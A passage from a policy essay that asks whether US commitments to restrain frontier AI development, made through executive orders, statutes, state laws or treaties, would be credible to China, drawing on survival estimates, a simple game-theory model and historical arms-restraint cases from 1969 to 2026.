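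*Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, by Myrick and Wang, reports the one experiment carried out in China. It surveyed 2,046 Chinese adults, half of whom read passages adapted from Chinese media about extreme polarization in America. Reading them did not change people's views of American strength or the future of US foreign policy, or make them favour a more assertive China, perhaps because they had already seen similar coverage. The experiment was designed to test whether polarization emboldens America's rivals, so it does not show whether Chinese officials would trust an American promise.

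### Survival in numbers

The sceptical argument is that a rival should discount an executive order, but it doesn't establish by how much. Suppose the party opposed to an order wins the White House half the time, which is close to the record since 1952, and then keeps the order one time in five, which is an invented figure. Suppose also that a president from the party that issued the order always keeps it.

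chance of surviving one election = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

chance of surviving two elections = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The second result is approximate, because a president who has kept an order for four years will probably keep it after being re-elected. Most of the uncertainty lies in how often the other party would keep the order:

| Chance that the other party keeps the order | Survives one election | Survives two elections |
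|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One in five | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| One in two | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 17 in 20, roughly the average for all orders | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The last row shows that the historical average could be very misleading for an order that one party has promised to repeal. Even the commitment in the first row, however, has some value. These figures leave out the risk that presidents will abandon their own policies, as Trump briefly did when he called off the signing in May 2026. A 10 percent chance of that in each term would lower 0.6 to 0.54.

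How much this matters depends on when the benefits arrive. Suppose a president makes a promise at the start of a term that is meant to last twelve years. It should hold for the first four, has a 0.6 chance of holding for the next four, and a 0.36 chance of holding for the last four:

4 + (0.6 × 4) + (0.36 × 4) ≈ 7.8 years

If China gained something from each year of American restraint, it could expect nearly two-thirds of the full benefit. But if it most feared that the United States would resume at full speed after Chinese developers had slowed down, the years already gained would do little to reassure it, and the 0.36 would matter most.

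### What a signature can't undo

A policy may outlive the order that created it. Agencies hire specialists and write procedures, contracts run for years, and companies that have built testing teams may keep them after the law no longer requires them to report the results. The difference between 21 and 30 percent in *Executive action that lasts* gives this some support.

But it matters which parts survive. The guidance finished under Biden's order outlasted it for a while, but the duty to report ended with it. Companies kept testing their models because they need to test them to sell them, and a company racing its rivals would do the same.

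Presidents can also suddenly revoke old orders. According to the same article, the federal office for environmental justice, which dates from the early 1990s, had outlasted public opposition from both Bush and Trump. In January 2025, Trump revoked the environmental justice order that Bill Clinton had signed in 1994.

A promise of restraint should include a physical change that a new president could not undo by signing an order. Patell and Guest's idea of placing AI chips under another country's control would do this. Under a rule against large training runs, the chips would stay in American data centres, ready for such runs as soon as a president cancelled the rule.

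### Promises shorter than a presidency

The first premise is too strong. A commitment has to last only as long as the bargain requires, and in AI that may be only months. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks models can complete, mainly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would roughly triple in six months and grow about a hundredfold in two years.

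A six-month pause is also unlikely to meet a new president. If it began at a random point in a four-year term, the chance that an inauguration would fall within it is 6 in 48, or one in eight. Using the earlier figure of 0.6 for surviving an election:

(7/8 × 1) + (1/8 × 0.6) = 0.95

A president who signed an order in early 2027 would have about two years before the next inauguration. If METR's trend continues, that is long enough for today's most dangerous model to become ordinary. When a promise is short, a successor is much less likely to cancel it than the president who made it is to reconsider.

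This objection is strong, but it doesn't hold for every order. If developers only paused training, they could keep collecting data, improving their methods and installing chips, and might recover much of the lost time within weeks of restarting. A few months of secret cheating would also be worth more when progress is fast. And if both governments know that a promise will probably end in January 2029, each has reason to spend 2028 preparing for the race to resume.

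### When the exit enforces the bargain

The ability to cancel an order, which has so far counted against it, would be necessary if American restraint depended on Chinese restraint. Washington would need to be able to end its restraint if China cheated, because otherwise China could cheat without losing anything.

Game theorists have a simple model of this. Suppose that two governments choose every three months whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A government that races while the other holds back gets 5. Each holds back until it sees the other race, and then races for good. (The points are invented.)

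A government that cheats gains 2 points at once, but then loses 2 points in every later round for which the arrangement would have lasted. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the arrangement continues into the next round is at least:

(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

If the risk of cancellation is spread evenly, an order with a 0.6 chance of surviving four years has about a 0.97 chance of surviving any three months. That is far above the 0.5 needed for cooperation in this model, so even a fragile order can support cooperation if the governments can check on each other every three months. If they could check only once every four years, the chance would be 0.6, which is barely enough. Fast detection can therefore make up for a good deal of political instability.

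The result depends heavily on how much a side gains by cheating. If racing alone for three months were worth 100 points instead of 5, the required chance would rise to about 0.98, and the bargain would fail. Patell and Guest's extreme case, near-total dominance, is an example of such a large gain.

The threat to resume deters cheating only if resumption depends on whether China cheats. A president can cancel an executive order because China broke its word, but also because of a campaign promise or a donor's request, and Beijing can prevent only the first. The ideal instrument would be easy for a president to end after a Chinese breach, but hard to end simply because an American election had changed who was in office.

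### A statute

An act of Congress comes closer to this than an order does, because the other party would usually need the White House, a House majority and 60 Senate votes to repeal it. If that party won the presidency half the time and could then assemble those votes one time in ten (another invented number), the law would have a 0.95 chance of surviving one election and about a 0.90 chance of surviving two.

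In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would go further than either president's order on frontier models. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and forbid them to deploy a system until they complied, with fines of at least $1 million a day. If both houses have not passed the bill when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

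Such a law would also be informative because it would be hard to pass. A president could not get it through Congress on a whim, and support from both parties would give Beijing some evidence about the next president, whoever won. However, the bill contains no offer to China, so a Congress that wanted mutual restraint would have to add one.

Beijing has also recently seen an American president decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. On his first day in office Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended that instruction over the rest of the year. The delay suited ByteDance, but a president who can suspend a law against a Chinese company could presumably also suspend one that restrained American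 companies, at least until someone persuaded a court to intervene.

### State laws

California has already put part of Biden's approach into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. The largest of these developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

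No president can revoke this law the way Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump tried to weaken state AI laws by other means. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous, and asked for a proposal that Congress could use to override such laws. Only a court or Congress can remove a state law, and the next president could revoke Trump's order.

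As a commitment to China, though, the California law has two serious defects. First, like Biden's order, it requires disclosure but doesn't make anyone slow down. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Second, the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California could not offer Beijing to tighten its law if China did the same, or threaten to relax it if China cheated. The law can still keep disclosure going in the years between presidents who want it.

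### Treaties and other agreements

A treaty is a more obvious way to make a promise to a foreign government. In *The President and International Commitments*, Martin (2003) argued that treaties are believable because it is hard to win two-thirds of the Senate. A president could usually choose an executive agreement instead, so taking the harder route signals an intention to comply. Martin tested this on 4,953 American agreements from 1980 to 1999. Presidents tended to use treaties for more valuable relationships, such as those with richer countries, and a president's strength in the Senate did not explain the choice.

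Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, measured how long 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 lasted. A typical agreement had an estimated 15% chance of ending within that period if it was a treaty and 50% if it was an executive agreement. Treaties still lasted longer after Nyarko accounted for the subject, the partner country, the president and the balance of power in the Senate.

That doesn't prove that a treaty makes a president keep a promise. If Martin is right, presidents who already mean to keep their word are more likely to choose treaties, and an insincere president's promise wouldn't last any longer as a treaty. There is also little precedent for using treaties this way, since they made up only 1 percent of the defence agreements in Nyarko's data.

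Legal scholars disagree about whether a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress is harder to leave. *Samsons or Methuselahs*, a reply to Nyarko, sets out the dispute. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) argues against treaties because a treaty loses its direct effect in American law when a president withdraws from it, while legislation passed by both houses to approve an agreement remains in force after the president withdraws.

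Presidents have withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved by wide margins. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 without asking the Senate, and the United States left six months later. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Trump withdrew from it in August 2019 after six months' notice.

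Both treaties nevertheless lasted about three decades. Each survived three changes of party in the White House and ended under the president who took office in the fourth. Executive Order 14110 and the Iran deal did not survive one such change. If an order had only a one-in-five chance of surviving each change of party, its chance of surviving three would be less than 1 percent.

The reasons for the two withdrawals also differ, which matters for a conditional bargain. Trump left the INF Treaty after both he and Obama had accused Russia of breaking it with a new missile, so the exit was at least partly a penalty for cheating. Bush, who made no such accusation, left the ABM Treaty because he wanted defences that it prohibited.

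On this evidence, the strongest American commitment on AI would be an agreement with China that Congress wrote into law, with limits that lapsed if China broke its side. Someone would have to judge whether China had done so. Congress tried something similar in 2015 with a law that required the president to certify the Iran deal every 90 days. In October 2017 Trump declined, although inspectors had found no violation, saying the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. An AI law that left the judgment about China to the president alone would be only a little harder to escape than an executive order.

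## Have rivals believed presidential decisions to hold back?

Several presidents have given up a weapon, or a way of testing or using one, without a statute or treaty behind the decision. Moscow matched one of these decisions within eight days but built a huge secret weapons programme after another, so it did not judge them by their legal form alone.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon declared that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. He set out the policy in a memorandum to his officials, which any successor could have withdrawn. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, he extended the policy to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over three years but continued research on defences.

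When Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States gave up a working arsenal. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that made the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. But the sacrifice was smaller than this suggests. Officials called the weapons unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government with hostile plans could also have decided that it didn't need biological weapons.

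The decision was hard for Moscow to check, because a laboratory that develops vaccines looks much like one that develops weapons. Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, with on-site inspections. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, and American and Soviet negotiators then dropped the inspections. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

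A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Seven or eight were reserve factories, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

Soviet officials had some reason to think Nixon's renunciation was false, because American agencies had told them it was. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

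Historians are unsure how much harm the deception did. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, thought it might have led to a large expansion of work on anthrax. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed Americans were doing the same. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists in the programme.

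The two judgments are compatible if the false reports enlarged one part of the programme but were not the reason for it. Leitenberg also points out that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American deception, but papers that late are weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971. It seems more telling that the Soviet programme continued even though Soviet intelligence spent two decades looking for a site for the supposed American programme and never found one.

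Soviet scientists had their own reasons to want a biological weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and that biologists appealed to the military in order to bring genetic engineering into the country. He also considers the foreign threats Soviet leaders saw and how their armed forces acquired weapons. The documents on the decision remain classified, so distrust of Nixon may have played a larger part than anyone can now show.

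The Soviet programme is poor evidence that Soviet leaders disbelieved Nixon's renunciation, because they might have pursued it even if they had trusted him completely. A government may cheat to keep up with a rival it believes is cheating, or to gain an advantage over one it believes has disarmed.

American presidents kept to Richard Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons, but it rested on presidential authority alone for only about five years, under Nixon and Gerald Ford, both Republicans. The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention by 90 votes to none in December 1974, and it took effect in March 1975. The treaty was therefore already in force when the presidency next changed parties.

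### Nuclear weapons, 1991

George H. W. Bush announced his own unilateral cuts on 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States would destroy its roughly 1,300 nuclear artillery shells and 850 warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are built for the battlefield rather than for striking the enemy's homeland, from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. The navy then had about 500 such weapons deployed. Bush kept nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe and reserved the option of returning weapons to ships in a crisis.

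He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with a very similar list, to which he added nuclear mines, a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a cut of 700,000 troops. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

Gorbachev's speed suggests that he took Bush's offer seriously, but he also had urgent reasons to accept it. The Soviet army had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons spread across republics that were about to become independent. Bush was worried about the same weapons, which is partly why he made the offer when he did. By May 1992 all of them were back in Russia.

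A treaty would have taken too long. Negotiating the START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, had taken nine years, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Bush spoke. Because Bush didn't need the Senate's consent, he could make an offer while a single government in Moscow could still answer it.

Much of what Bush promised also required physical changes. Host governments in Europe and Asia saw the weapons leave, and the withdrawals were complete by mid-1992. The United States then spent years dismantling warheads, and took apart the last artillery shells in 2003. A later president could have ordered stored weapons back onto ships, but rebuilding the shells would have required new factories and taken several years.

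The 1991 initiatives included no inspections or exchange of figures, so Washington could not tell how fully Russia complied. Estimates of the Soviet tactical nuclear stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 weapons. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, expressed considerable concern that Russia had not done everything it had promised. Moscow replied that it had acted out of goodwill and was under no obligation. In 2018 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among the commitments that Russia had violated.

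But incomplete compliance can still involve large cuts. US officials have put Russia's current stockpile of tactical weapons at between 1,000 and 2,000. Comparing the highest figure for today with the lowest for 1991 gives the smallest reduction these estimates allow:

1 − (2,000 ÷ 12,000) ≈ 83 percent

Some of this fall would have happened without Bush, as warheads aged and Russia ran short of money.

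On the American side, Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama kept to the policy, and Obama went further by retiring a nuclear cruise missile that the navy had held in storage. Trump proposed a new one in 2018. Biden tried to cancel it, but in December 2023 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to develop the missile and have it ready by 2034. A president's voluntary restraint had lasted three decades, and a statute did most to end part of it. Beijing might therefore doubt Americans who say that only Congress can make a reliable promise.

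### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 that the United States would stop conducting destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. A Chinese test in 2007 had created about twice as many.

The United States gave up little by pledging not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It had last hit a satellite in 2008, with a missile fired from a navy cruiser, and it kept the missiles. It also operated more satellites than any other country, so it had the most to lose from debris. The pledge was even less formal than an executive order, and a president could abandon it by ordering a test. But no president could do so secretly, because radars in many countries would detect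 the debris within hours. It is therefore one of the few promises in this field that a rival can check without anyone's permission.

By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had made the same promise, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and every member of the European Union. Most of these countries had no anti-satellite missile to test. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all governments to make the promise. China and Russia voted against. India, the only other country to have destroyed a satellite with a missile, abstained.

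Chinese diplomats objected mainly that the pledge restricted only one type of test and left the United States free to develop, keep and use the weapons. China and Russia preferred their own draft treaty against weapons in space, which Washington rejected because it had no means of verification and did not cover ground-based missiles. Beijing could raise both objections while believing that the pledge was sincere, and still see no reason to join, because a country that had finished its tests was asking others to give up theirs.

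Trump appears never to have withdrawn Harris's pledge, and no country seems to have carried out a destructive test of this kind since Russia did in 2021. Trump's plan to put missile interceptors in orbit has alarmed China far more than resuming tests might, but it doesn't break the pledge. The pledge has probably survived a change of party because few people in Washington want to break it. Testing would endanger American satellites, and no candidate had campaigned against the pledge.

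### Human control over nuclear weapons, 2024

Of these cases, the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 comes closest to a promise of restraint on AI. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes a White House statement in which both men agreed that humans must keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI.

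Before the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, China had never said that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that Beijing had resisted declaring this publicly. The United States gave up nothing new, because Biden's national security memorandum of the previous month had already prohibited using AI to bypass nuclear launch procedures. In Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), an official describes human control as a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start.

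MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was never a bargain, because neither government made its policy depend on the other's and each favored human control for its own reasons. They say the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. China's timing supports this view. It agreed when Biden had nine weeks left in office and his party had already lost the election, so it can hardly have been counting on him to enforce the promise.

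After Trump took office, nobody scheduled the second round of the AI talks that Biden's officials had begun in Geneva, and Fudan University's researchers say the dialogue was at a standstill until the two governments revived it in May 2026. In June, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum. Congress had already put a related principle into the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, making it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision sets no penalty, but the principle no longer depended on Biden's word alone.

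### Humans in military decisions, 2026

The statement after the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 concerns a different subject. On television the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

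China's official account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Xi had already used the phrase in Washington in September, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Trump names "super intelligence" only as an area for more cooperation, alongside agriculture and energy.

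| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, 2026, according to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or "major" military actions | AI in general |
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement | Control |
| Status | Both leaders affirmed it | Both leaders agreed to it | Xi said the countries should do it |
| Where it appears | White House statement | Television interview | Official summary of the meeting |

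Bessent's version covers far more weapons than Biden's statement did, but it requires less of the people in charge of them. A person who approves a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision but may not meaningfully control it. Bessent also said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". A general could comply with that by ordering an attack and leaving a swarm of drones to choose whom to kill. Probably neither army ever planned to let a machine start a major operation by itself.

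*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two governments have not published a joint text. On 20 November, Trump described the guardrails as still to come, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. China's official account does not mention military AI. Governments leave a good deal out of such summaries, so the omission isn't a denial, but Chinese officers cannot learn from the account what Xi agreed to on the subject.

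### Did the 2024 promise outlive a change of party?

Trump has kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions, as far as anyone outside the government can tell, but he has not publicly repeated Biden's promise to do so. He had a good opportunity in Shenzhen. On the day he met Xi there, the two of them and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration on peace. Its four points, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), include the old formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and a plan for talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though one more sentence would have extended the Lima statement to Russia.

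The declaration's drafters may have left out human control to keep the text short and uncontroversial. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) calls the document symbolic and notes that it sets no timetable for the nuclear talks. The omission is therefore weak evidence that Trump, Xi or Putin objected to human control.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This practice has probably lasted because neither side was tempted to change it, since no president or general secretary has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. A government racing to lead in AI would be about as likely to make the Lima statement as a cautious one, so Beijing could learn little from it about American restraint on AI in general.

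That could change if leaders came to fear that an attack would kill them before they could respond. During the Cold War, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system for retaliation but settled on Perimeter, which left the final decision to officers in a bunker. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and more reason to worry about losing them in a first strike. The promise would matter more in such a crisis, but none has occurred since it was made.

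Armed forces on both sides already have stronger reasons to automate other decisions, such as shooting down missiles or guiding drones whose radio links are jammed. A promise to keep humans in control of those decisions would be harder to honor, and a rival would learn more from it. In June 2026 Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, so the new directive may be a better guide to American intentions than Bessent's television remarks.

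### What the 2023 order had in common with these cases

| Decision | Could the rival check it? | Did the rival have its own reasons to do the same? | What did the rival do? | What became of it in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Hardly | Few | Signed a treaty and secretly broke it | Became a treaty in 1975 |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Partly | Strong ones | Made similar cuts, with later doubts about compliance | Lasted through several presidents, partly eroding now |
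| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Easily | Weak ones | Declined to join | Apparently still in force |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | No | Strong ones | Made the same statement | Apparently still the practice |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | The rules, but not the reports | Some | Criticised it; Washington had proposed no exchange | Revoked in 2025 |

The table has too few cases to support any calculation, but it does suggest that whether a rival believes an American pledge is a separate question from whether it copies it. China refused to join the anti-satellite pledge, which it could verify, but matched the American promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which it could not. In both 1991 and 2024, the rival acted on its own interests, and an American announcement gave it a convenient occasion.

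Verification matters more when the rival is tempted to cheat. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for two decades, and American officials learned its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons but harder to monitor than satellites. Outsiders can see a data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they can't see what model the company is training or whether a promised safety test took place.

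The text of Executive Order 14110 was public, so Beijing could read the thresholds and the list of dangerous capabilities. But American companies sent their reports to the Commerce Department in confidence, so a Chinese official could not have told whether the reports were honest or whether anyone in Washington had acted on them.

More importantly, Executive Order 14110 contained no restraint that Beijing could match. Bush named classes of weapons that would leave their bases and asked Moscow to remove the same classes. Biden only required American developers to report information to their own government. If China had copied section 4.2 exactly, both governments would have known more about their own companies, but development in both countries would have continued at the same speed. China also already had its own registration and testing rules.

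The AI order also faced organised opposition at home, which the other decisions did not when they were made. Nixon's generals still had nuclear weapons, and Bush's navy was glad to be rid of bombs that complicated port visits. Trump was campaigning against the AI order within weeks. The anti-satellite pledge came from the same administration as the order and had no firmer legal basis, yet it apparently remains in force, so politics seems to explain their different fates.

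Judging by the 1991 exchange, Beijing would learn more about American restraint if a president halted one dangerous kind of training run in the United States for six months, let foreign experts check the largest data centres, and said the halt would continue only if China did the same. The president would need more power over private companies than Biden claimed in 2023. The Chinese government would also have to fear the same models, much as Gorbachev worried about the weapons in his breakaway republics.
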